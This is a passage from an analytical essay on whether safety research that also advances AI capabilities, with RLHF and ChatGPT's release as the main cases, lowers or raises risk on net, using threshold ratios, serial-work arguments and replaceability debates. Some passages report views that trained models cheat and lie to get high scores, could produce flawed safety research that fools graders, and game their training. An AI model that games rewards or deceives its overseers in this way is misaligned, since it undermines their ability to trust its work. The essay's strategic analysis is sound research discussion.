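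One critic thought an average was misleading because safety researchers are unusually good at imagining very advanced AI and so have a disproportionate share of the important ideas. The critic's main example was human feedback. Christiano answered that clever ideas matter less than the willingness to spend money on larger models. He thinks that people worried about safety sped up AI, to the extent that they did, mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which was meant to improve capabilities. The 1% figure covers only side effects, so it doesn't justify deliberate scaling.

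Estimates for single projects vary more. In the RLHF essay, Christiano guesses that their own work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. In the comments, Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated 8 to 16 weeks. If a year of safety work at arrival is worth 30 units, the lowest of these estimates implies a loss of about half a unit and the highest a loss of about nine. A project's defenders and critics could therefore agree on its safety contribution and on X and still disagree about whether it reduces risk on net.

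### Which week the world loses

Christiano adds that a surge of attention to AI like the one ChatGPT caused could come a week sooner without doing much harm, because people did so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which the lost week is the last one before arrival, when people may be doing more to reduce risk than in any other week.

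How much safety research is lost when advanced AI arrives earlier depends on why that research speeds up over time. Some of the growth just takes time, as students finish their degrees and slow theoretical projects mature, and an earlier arrival cuts off the last part of it. But some of it is a reaction to the systems people see. If ChatGPT comes out a week early, the surge of safety research that follows also comes a week early. In the extreme case, everything after some quiet week in 2018 happens a week earlier, and only that week's research is lost.

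The two cases can give opposite answers. Suppose the world does 50 units of capability work and 1 unit of safety work a year today, and will do 100 and 30 a year at arrival. The project adds 1 unit of safety work and 5 of capability work. If safety work follows the calendar, arrival comes a twentieth of a year sooner and the world loses 1.5 units of safety work, for a net loss of 0.5 units. If everything moves forward together, the world skips a tenth of a year at today's pace and loses 0.1 units, for a net gain of 0.9.

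In the RLHF essay, Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people can study systems much closer to posing a risk, because only those systems will deceive people or game their training in interesting ways. If he is right, the timing of much of the best work depends on the level of capability rather than the date, and small accelerations now will not prevent it. The opposing view is that the essential work is slow and has to start early.

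### Work that more people cannot finish sooner

The lost-time calculation treats all units of safety work as interchangeable. Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that most defenses of mixed projects rest on this mistake. Some safety research is serial work, with steps that must be done in order.

Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. A group of 180 could finish them in five years. More realistically, 1,800 people could finish them in ten, if a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. The four pieces can be done at the same time, so the serial work takes 25 years in total.

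Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the work that must be done in sequence takes 25 years, which leaves one year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years for that work. Soares calls this "a death sentence", even if the project also completes all 900 years of the work that can be done in parallel.

In the general condition s/c > b/a, a has fallen to zero for parallel work, because more of it can't save a world that runs out of serial time. The harm from lost time, b, is still positive, so the threshold b/a is infinite and no amount of parallel progress makes up for the loss.

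The harm comes all at once, though. If the world does 100 units of capability work a year, its spare year amounts to 100 units. If each project adds 5 units, the first twenty would do no damage, but the twenty-first would be fatal because the spare year would already be used up.

Nobody knows how much time there is to spare, so an earlier arrival lowers the chance of finishing the serial work gradually instead of all at once. Suppose the spare time is equally likely to be anything from ten years too little to ten years too much, and the parallel work has an independent 80% chance of getting done. Each year of earlier arrival then lowers the chance of finishing the serial work by 5 percentage points, and 18 days lowers it by 0.25 points. To break even, the project must raise the parallel work's 80% chance by more than 0.4 points. This threshold is no longer infinite, but one person-year out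 of 900 is unlikely to raise the chance that much.

A project that advances the serial work itself is easier to judge, because both effects can be measured in time. A theoretical result that shortens the longest chain by three months and brings arrival forward by 18 days helps on net.

This is why Soares doesn't oppose all research that might advance capabilities. Soares is much more positive about theoretical work on the nature of minds and optimization, often called agent foundations, even though it might do so. More of its progress is serial, and its researchers are less likely to publish results that beat the state of the art. Soares puts most current work somewhere between the extremes. Observing how present systems behave can be split among many people, but finding the right concepts is hard to divide up and may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a flawed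 framework and can see past it.

### How long is the chain?

Soares's evidence that alignment needs such work comes mainly from the history of mathematics and physics. General relativity needed someone to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, and Soares doubts that a larger team would have finished much faster. If a field has to go through three such rounds, it won't finish them in five years, even if it becomes huge and famous. Soares has also reported that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions instead of speeding up the existing ones. If every direction takes 30 years, adding people to new ones doesn't produce a solution any sooner.

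A reader replied that research times are not fixed in this way. Suppose each of n independent directions takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of a breakthrough in any year. The first success then comes after 30/n years on average, so ten directions would produce one in about three years. Ten separate searches would shorten the wait as much as making a single search ten times as fast. But if every direction needs at least ten years of groundwork, adding more searches cannot produce an answer in three. The disagreement is about how long that minimum is, which nobody has measured.

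Other readers objected to the toy model. Its parallel pieces take five years each, so they are serial too, only shorter, and "more parallel" and "less parallel" would be more accurate labels. It is also hard to tell beforehand which work will turn out to be the bottleneck. And if institutions never assign enough people to the 900 parallel years, the world fails even with the serial work complete. Someone also pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from theory, whereas engineering often speeds up enormously when many people join, as in wartime. A defender replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it, but that many engineers can help once somebody invents the framework.

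Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on AI strategy, asked Soares for numbers. Cotton-Barratt wrote that nearly every action affects when AI arrives, and that other effects often matter more, such as the attitudes of the people who build it. He cares most about how much time passes between people understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. He estimated that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. By that estimate, extending it from two years to three is worth about 0.3 to 0.6%. A project that brings the understanding forward without changing when superintelligence arrives would then do good, even though it is plainly capability research.

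One critic answered that the interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it. Another asked why capability work by safety-minded people would not bring the end of the interval forward as much as its beginning. Cotton-Barratt's figures are intuitive guesses, but they show how small the disputed effects are. Soares gives no matching figure for a lost month, so even a researcher who fully accepts the serial argument can't calculate from it what an 18-day delay is worth.

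### Capability work has serial limits too

The serial argument assumes that safety research depends more on long chains of steps than capability research does. If capability research also has to wait on such chains, a project that adds only parallel capability work won't make AGI arrive any sooner, and c/g overstates the harm. One of Soares's readers raised this objection and guessed that Soares thinks AGI needs few further serial steps.

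The asymmetry goes back at least to 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that work on unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research", so a richer world with more researchers would speed it up more than work on friendly AI. A follow-up post, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, repeats that safety depends more on insights that build on one another, while unfriendly AI gains more from raw computing power. This was only a likely guess, and one defender put the odds at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that friendly AI has problems harder to divide among researchers than the many cobbled-together designs that might produce unfriendly AI.

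Christiano's views leave less room for an asymmetry between safety and capability research. Christiano estimates that 10% more capability researchers yield 3% more speed, so an added researcher contributes only about a third as much as the average one. The RLHF essay also says that capability research has diminishing returns to simultaneous effort. If most of the valuable safety work also has to wait for more dangerous systems, then both kinds of research depend partly on earlier capability advances.

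*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a fuller account of why capability research is hard to divide. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, starts with a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many engineers join the team, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. AI research has two similar limits. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens a single experiment. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine their results.

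Trammell therefore adds a quantity that the usual growth models leave out, parallelization technology, which is the means of dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, progress can explode as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may be faster than today without accelerating forever.

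The slower cases would leave more calendar time for serial safety work. They also change which capability contributions do harm. When AI researchers are plentiful but hard to coordinate, another ordinary research idea may barely bring arrival forward, while a better way to organize thousands of AI agents could bring it forward a lot. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how strong these limits are. In one proposed experiment, researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

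These limits weaken the claim that only safety work is serial, but they don't refute it. Capability research can be hard to parallelize and still have shorter chains of steps that must be done in order than alignment research does.

### How much safety work there will be near arrival

The threshold is f/g at arrival, so estimating it requires a forecast of safety spending. In a debate, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk looks. If research is proportional to spending and the rest goes to capabilities, the threshold is between about 0.05 and 1. The project with a ratio of 0.2 passes as long as alignment's share of investment is below one sixth.

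The other researcher expected only 1 to 5%, and doubted that money and time would turn into effective research. That gives a threshold of 0.05 or less. Taken at face value, this means that someone more pessimistic about safety spending should worry less about mixed projects, because an earlier arrival would displace so little safety research. Weighting by impact makes this result somewhat less odd. If alignment is hard, a world that spends 1% on it will probably fail anyway, and the worlds where the outcome is close are ones that spend more.

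Christiano also expected concern about risk to delay AI by three to six months if the dangers look significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical bad case. If people pause when systems start to look dangerous, rather than on a fixed date, a mixed project makes the pause start earlier but doesn't shorten it. The safety research people do during the pause isn't lost, so it shouldn't count toward f.

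Automation could change the rates of safety and capability work far more than spending does. The table below shows results for the project with 1 unit of safety and 5 of capability, assuming that the rates start at 3 units of safety work and 100 of capability work a year and that AI multiplies them before arrival.

| What AI speeds up | Safety work a year | Capability work a year | Arrival comes sooner by | Net effect on safety work |
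|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 100 | 18 days | +0.85 |
| Both 100 times | 300 | 10,000 | 4 hours | +0.85 |
| Capabilities 100 times, safety 10 times | 30 | 10,000 | 4 hours | +0.985 |
| Safety 100 times, capabilities 10 times | 300 | 1,000 | 2 days | −0.5 |

If AI accelerates safety and capabilities research equally, the sign of the project's net effect doesn't change. The project then brings arrival forward by only a few hours, but each lost hour would have contained far more research. The project looks worst when AI is especially good at safety research, because the last days before arrival are then so productive. It looks best when AI accelerates capabilities research more than safety research, which is the outcome *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warned about. But a gain of 0.985 units may be worthless when safety has fallen that far behind.

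Automation can also shorten serial work if AI thinks faster than people, but adding copies alone won't help. A thousand identical AI researchers can't do the third step of an argument before the second. Trammell points out that copies of one model also share its biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If the serial work consists of thinking and AI does it ten times as fast as people, a 25-year chain of work takes two and a half years. Experiments that have to run for a set time would still take just as long.

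All this assumes that people can trust the research. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports Christiano's view that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Such a model could produce safety research that satisfies its graders but is wrong. People would then have to check the research, and checking might become the new serial bottleneck.

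### If arrival is only a few years off

Forecast timelines have shortened a great deal since Soares imagined 26 years. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano now expects much faster capability gains in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a researcher at METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can handle, reviews forecasts made on January 14 for all of 2026. By February, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

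If AI is three years away, a chain of work that takes people 25 years will not finish in time, whether or not a project takes away another 18 days. For that chain, losing those days does almost no harm, just as extra parallel work has almost no value when serial time is about to run out. Soares concedes in a footnote that AI would have to arrive later than Soares's median forecast to leave decades for the work, but usually pictures success in scenarios with more time. This again gives more weight to scenarios where the outcome is still open. It supports the argument about long chains only while a slow arrival remains reasonably probable, and recent progress has made it less so.

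The serial argument still applies when a chain of research steps would take about as long as the time that remains. Suppose safety teams improve their methods by testing them on each new generation of models, and each round takes six months, so three years allow six rounds. A project that brings the arrival forward by 18 days removes a tenth of a round, and ten such projects remove a whole one. Eighteen days is 0.2% of 26 years but 1.7% of three years.

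Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon also lower the value of some safety contributions. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and a co-author (2026) argue that people who study AI strategy should postpone whatever later AI could do better. They guess that AI will multiply the capacity for such research a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. The field could then do a year of today's work in under four days. Work done now could therefore be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it informs an earlier decision, improves the automated research itself or needs a long time to mature. For example, they say that work on how beings of vastly different scales can live together in healthy ways may have to begin now, because it might need a lot of serial time.

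This reasoning is about strategy, but it also applies to a mixed technical project. If AI would have produced the project's safety result in an afternoon, well before the dangerous period, then s is close to zero. A method for checking AI-written safety research is different, because people need it before they can rely on that research.

This could all go wrong if the automated help comes late or is unreliable. In the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt?*, a commenter warns against treating that possibility as a small discount on the value of present work. The commenter says that people who work on a problem in case AI can't help in time should picture those worlds specifically and ask how much they could change there, adding that such worlds probably look significantly worse than the rest. Human safety research matters most in those worlds, and so does each week that a mixed project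 takes away.

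## What would have happened without the project

The calculations so far count a project's whole safety contribution as a benefit and its whole capability contribution as a harm. That is right only if nobody else would have produced the same results. Replaceability is the degree to which others would have produced them anyway.

### The effective ratio

Let p be the probability that, without the project, other people would have reached its safety result before arrival. Let q be the probability that they would have reached its capability result soon enough for arrival to come on the same date anyway. On average, the project then adds s(1 − p) units of safety and c(1 − q) units of capability. It lowers risk if

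s(1 − p) / c(1 − q) > b/a,

where b/a is the threshold ratio, as before. The left side is the project's effective ratio. Here it is for a project with 5 units of each kind.

| p | q | Safety it really adds | Capability it really adds | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |

If the threshold is 3, the project passes only when p is 0.2 and q is 0.9. Safety researchers usually have that case in mind when they say companies would have found the capability result anyway. The bottom row is the opposite case, such as a project that combines a safety finding several university groups are about to publish with an engineering trick nobody else has noticed.

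These discounts are too large if the people who would have found the result use the time they save for other productive work. Suppose a company was about to spend 5 units of capability work on the same problem. Once the project publishes, the company can copy the method and spend those 5 units on other capability work, so the world ends up 5 units ahead. The full discount applies only if the company would have found the result as a by-product of other work, or if it repeats the work anyway. The same applies to safety teams.

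### One discovery with two effects

A company that invented human feedback training purely to sell chatbots would also have ended up with models that make up fewer facts. When both effects come from one discovery, anyone else who made it would produce both, so p equals q. The factors (1 − p) and (1 − q) then cancel, and the effective ratio is s/c.

"Somebody would have done it anyway" is therefore a weak defense of such a project. If p and q are both 0.9, the project's effect on risk is a tenth as large but has the same sign, so a project that would have raised risk by 0.1 points still raises it by 0.01. A researcher who plays down the capability gain as inevitable while taking full credit for the safety gain is using a q of 0.9 and a p of 0 for the same discovery.

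A commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed human feedback training anyway, his work on it was roughly neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot, and that most work in science and engineering has only these effects.

The "different way" can make p and q differ. Companies wanted models that follow instructions, and they might have got them through a patchwork of cruder fixes. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says it was good to push people toward something cleaner and more flexible, in which developers can change what the model gets rewarded for. If the cruder fixes would have sold just as well but people would have learned less about alignment from them, then q is high, p is lower, and the effective ratio is better than s/c.

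### Results that come a few months sooner

Without the project, others would usually have found the result later. A single probability that they would have found it doesn't show how much later. If advanced AI requires a particular result, someone will always find that result before advanced AI arrives, but finding it sooner can still change the arrival date.

If others would have found the same result six months later and followed it up in the same way, the project brings forward the arrival of advanced AI by at most six months. The actual speedup is normally much smaller, because most other research would have carried on in the meantime.

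For example, suppose a method makes capability research 2% faster and safety research 10% faster, and others would have found it six months later. The world does 100 units of capability work and 3 units of safety work a year, so over those six months the method adds 1 unit of capability work and 0.15 units of safety work. The extra capability work brings arrival forward by a hundredth of a year, or just under four days. If the world is still doing 3 units of safety work a year at arrival, it loses 0.03 units, for a net gain of 0.12. If it is doing 30 units a year by then, it loses 0.3 units, for a net loss of 0.15. A one-year head start would double the gains and losses, but it wouldn't change whether the net effect is positive or negative.

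A six-month head start on a safety result is worth more when a long series of further steps has to wait for that result, because the whole series can then finish six months sooner. Christiano gave this kind of reason for working on human feedback early.

### Why Christiano worked on human feedback

According to the RLHF essay, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. Their reasons were mundane, mainly the cost, so they took little interest in the deeper problems he expected. People can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. Christiano wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. But all of these remedies also involve training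 AI on expensive feedback, so nobody could try them until the basic method worked.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start. An early test on language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Other people at OpenAI then built a product with it, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

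The essay argues that this work helped safety in several ways. Researchers can't study the failures that remain after a basic fix until somebody has built it. Building it also lets them check whether the failures they predicted occur and learn how to turn an idea on paper into a working system. Christiano thinks a safety community that avoided everything commercially useful might do no engineering at all, and would then be bad at it when it was needed.

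Christiano says that human feedback training was always going to happen, and that his team did it before others would have done it for commercial reasons. The benefit therefore had to come from what safety researchers did with the head start. He concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. He could have left human feedback to others and worked on something that suited small models. He calls this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact.

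The concession lowers s, but it doesn't follow that the work did harm, since the method also earned little money in those years. His estimate that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days covers 2017 to 2020, before the public had access to a chatbot.

### What ChatGPT cost in dollars and weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Oliver Habryka told Christiano that the release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, since the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own system for human feedback training was Anthropic, whose founders came from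 OpenAI.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it when few people had noticed how far language models had come. He expected people to notice soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and proposed asking how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far.

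Habryka then explained the $10 billion figure. He guessed that the world invested $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, that the figure varies by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products take off. By this estimate, products account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that amount. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept a 2 to 5% increase in investment.

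They still disagreed about how the money affected when powerful AI would arrive. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2 to 5% increase would bring it forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. This fits his separate guess that 10% more capability researchers make the field 3% faster. At that rate, 2 to 5% more investment makes the field 0.6 to 1.5% faster, which is two to five days over one year and one to two weeks over three.

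Habryka thought each of these dollars had three to five times the effect of an average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money would go to work aimed directly at AGI. He also gave some weight to ChatGPT having changed the race between companies much more than expected. He therefore estimated 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's 1 to 4. Since Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, his figures imply at least 4 to 8 weeks for that method. Christiano would assign it much less, since he thought a version of ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

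Christiano also complained that Habryka's way of assigning credit would account for far more than 100% of AI investment once it included OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and other causes. A commenter answered that credit can total more than 100% without any mistake. If two founders would each have given up without the other, each one's effect is the whole company, and the two effects add up to 200% of it. ΔR compares one world with another, so it is the right measure for one person's decision, but adding it up across people who depended on one another would count the same effect more than once.

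### Later evidence about the alternatives

A few months later, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was often hostile to users. Habryka believed, based on another writer's guesses, that Microsoft had trained it with the next best alternative to human feedback. He called the result economically unviable and took it as evidence that human feedback had mattered a lot. Christiano thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without reinforcement learning did not. Another commenter suggested that human feedback might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies largely consider the bad answers when deciding whether to release a product.

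Two of OpenAI's models offer a closer comparison. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used full reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who worked with these models most days for a year saw a large improvement from the base model to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another user found text-davinci-002 poor at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may also have changed other things between versions.

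John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that somebody could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning by having people edit the model's answers, training on the edited versions and repeating this several times. But this would have been non-trivial, and it would have looked "a bit more like RL" than ordinary imitation. The older OpenAI model also learned from human ratings. The closest substitutes for human feedback training therefore used human feedback too, so q depends on how narrowly one describes the result. Others could probably have managed without the specific algorithm, but it is less clear that they could have managed without people judging the model's answers.

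Schulman also said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and that its first fine-tuned versions were unreliable but excited everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If GPT-4 would have drawn the same attention without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that attention forward by about 15 weeks, and the arrival of powerful AI by at most that much. The top of Habryka's range is slightly above that limit. The speedup could be close to 15 weeks only if nearly all progress toward powerful AI had to wait for that attention.

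The limit could be too low. OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 only to developers, without releasing a free chatbot. Companies also don't always act on what they can already see. According to the journalist Karen Hao, the head of Google Research urged the company after GPT-3 came out to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT frightened them. The limit also applies only to the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not to the effect of training with human feedback, because OpenAI used that method on GPT-4 as well.

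Human feedback research may also have sped up AI before it made any product better. In Anthropic's recorded conversation between its co-founders, Amodei recalls that using human feedback on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models weren't smart enough for it. If OpenAI would otherwise have trained GPT-3 later, some of GPT-3's effect should count as part of human feedback research's contribution to capabilities, and Christiano's estimate of a few days may be too low. How much to add depends on OpenAI's other motives for scaling. Another co-founder recalls that the safety team also studied scaling to forecast AI trends, so that people would take safety seriously. Some of the team's colleagues wanted bigger models for their own sake.

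Christiano thinks that whether faster progress is good or bad depends on when it happens. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he supposed in 2023 that making AI look a year more advanced would bring forward the arrival of powerful AI by only half a year, since building chips, training people and developing products all take time. If a year of safety work near the end is worth two early ones, the speedup neither helps nor harms on net. He guessed that faster progress had turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, in which case he did most of his human feedback work while faster progress was still good. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts had checked data on AI and other technologies for signs that progress slows after a large advance, as Christiano's assumption implies. The preliminary result was that a large advance made no difference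 to the rate of progress afterward, which counts against his assumption, although the data were limited and the analysis was not rigorous.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." His call for a pause is consistent with his defense of the earlier work, because if superintelligence may be only a year away, there is hardly any time left for slower progress later to offset a speed-up today.

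### Conjecture's objections

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the argument from replaceability. Conjecture directed the post mainly at people who deliberately advance capabilities to help alignment, and wanted a much higher standard of proof for such work. But it used Christiano's essay as its example.

Conjecture's first objection is that markets are not efficient. A valuable idea gets picked up quickly only if many informed people compete for it, and before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge of language models, under little commercial pressure. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which it says a small circle around the text adventure game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it became widely known.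 Christiano doubted this story. He thought the technique was obvious to try on mathematics problems and had spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, so almost no time was lost.

Schulman's recollections partly support Conjecture. A summary of a later interview, *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, quotes him as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something like GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, a very valuable product could have been built three or four years before anyone made it. That is as much a reason to doubt a high p as it is to doubt a q of 0.9 for an idea that seems obvious only to the people who already have it.

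Conjecture also denied that the field was bound to take its present path. After GPT-2 and GPT-3, the field turned to scaling up large general models, but Conjecture thought researchers could have settled on smaller, specialized systems that would be safer. If so, without the project the field might have built different systems rather than the same ones a few months later, and that difference can't be measured in weeks.

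### Does a small head start compound?

Conjecture's second objection is that progress often looks exponential for a long time, so making a discovery early might have large effects later, even if others would have made it only a little later. Conjecture drew two curves of capability over time, and the one that started slightly higher reached the lethal level much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the "small" increase in the drawing was as much progress as the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. More generally, Shah said, if capability C grows according to dC/dt = kC, compounding does not increase the time a project saves. That time is how long everyone else would have needed to make the same gain now.

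One commenter wondered whether this would still hold if growth were hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate itself rises as capability rises. It does. Suppose the speed of progress is any function h of current capability, so that dC/dt = h(C). The time from the present level C₀ to the arrival level C₁ is

T = ∫ dC/h(C), taken from C₀ to C₁.

A project that raises capability from C₀ to C₀ + c removes the part of the integral between those two levels. That part equals the time the field would have taken to cover the same gap, and it does not depend on later growth.

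For a numerical check, start both kinds of growth at 10% a year. With exponential growth, a 1% gain saves ln(1.01)/0.1 years, or about 36 days. With hyperbolic growth, dC/dt = 0.1·C² and C = 1 today, capability becomes infinite after ten years. Starting from 1.01 instead, it does so after 9.90 years, which is again about 36 days sooner. If capability doubles every nine months, a 1% gain saves

9 × ln(1.01)/ln(2) ≈ 0.13 months,

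or about four days.

Conjecture replied to Shah that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment today and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. It would grow to $12.4 billion, but other investment would grow too. If total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra $2 billion puts it about 40 days ahead of where it would otherwise be. Ten years later, the total is $632 billion instead of $619 billion, which is still a lead of about 40 days.

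Compounding does affect how much a project's lead shrinks by arrival. In the earlier example, a lead of three months at today's pace shrank to 18 days, which is right if the field speeds up for outside reasons, such as more students graduating. If the field speeds up because capability itself drives progress, the project's capability gain grows too, and its lead stays at three months. Shah's method measures the gain at today's pace, which gives the three months, so it already includes compounding.

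Conjecture's original claim was about discoveries that others would have made slightly later, and the lasting effect of those is even smaller. Suppose someone else would have found the same 1% gain two months later. With exponential growth, the world without the project then catches up completely, so the arrival date doesn't change. With hyperbolic growth, the project makes the field about 1% faster for two months, which brings arrival forward by roughly 0.6 days.

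A project does more damage if it raises the growth rate. With a nine-month doubling time, a one-time gain of 1% in capability brings arrival forward by four days, however far off arrival is. Growth that is permanently 1% faster brings it forward by 11 days if arrival is three years away and 36 days if it is ten. New investment has this kind of effect because it pays for faster progress for as long as it lasts. Conjecture also mentioned this effect, arguing that chain-of-thought prompting attracted money by making models more impressive. This is a better argument than the one from the shape of the curve, and it is why Christiano and Habryka argued about dollars instead of how much smarter human feedback had made the model.

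### If everyone reasons the same way

Conjecture's remaining objection is that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations will quickly add up. That is true, but the safety contributions add up too. If each of a hundred projects lowers risk on net, all hundred together normally lower it too, unless people learn much less from the later ones.

In the same discussion, Christiano estimated the harm for the whole field at once, as a product of three numbers:

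- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1 to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

A × B × C is 1 to 10%, so the side effects cancel that share of the benefit of safety research. Christiano's figure was closer to 1%, partly because chips, product experience and new workers, as well as capability research, bring arrival closer. He thought most of the disagreement was about B, which other people in the safety community seemed to put at about 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. If B is 100%, the side effects cancel 10 to 100% of the benefit, and if B is 1,000%, they equal or outweigh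 it.

The objection is stronger when other safety researchers would do the work if the project didn't. Suppose five safety teams could each develop a method, and each believes there is a 90% chance that another of the five will. Each concludes that its own restraint would make little difference, so all five go ahead. If all five held back, a company might not find the method for another two years. A q of 0.9 is correct for one team deciding alone, but for a rule that all five would follow, q should be the chance that somebody outside the group finds the method in time, which could be close to zero. The same correction applies to p.

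### How many people are in the crowd

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner argues that a safety researcher's work can matter for capabilities even though a huge number of people already work on them, because the relevant group is much smaller than it looks. Steiner starts from about 300,000 people working in AI and about 300 in alignment. But the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that subfield's output at the conference. Many of those papers offered simple tricks for current products. Somebody who takes AGI seriously wants a kind of robustness that would matter for a superintelligent system, and that kind is more useful both for building such a system and for aligning it. Steiner guesses that this reduces the relevant group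 to about ten.

Steiner gives human feedback as an example of research where one person's work stood out even though the research was worth a great deal of money. Christiano worked on it for the sake of alignment before people looking for profit did.

Suppose n equally productive people would take two years to reach a result, and that their efforts simply add up. If one person leaves, the rest take 2/(n − 1) years longer. The delay is about three and a half minutes if n is 300,000, 15 days if n is 50, and nearly three months if n is ten.

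These delays affect one result, though, not the arrival of dangerous AI. If this kind of robustness makes up 2% of the work needed to reach dangerous AI, a person who does a tenth of it speeds up the total work by 0.2%, or about two days over three years. Steiner can therefore be right about the crowd of ten even if Christiano is right that safety research has a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

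When few people work on a problem, the safety result is also harder to replace. Few work on it because few think seriously about superintelligence, so few would have found its lessons for alignment either. Both p and q are then low, and the effective ratio stays close to s/c. A researcher in a field of ten is about as likely as one in a field of thousands to misjudge whether the work raises or lowers risk, but the mistake matters much more.

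## Who receives the result and what they do with it

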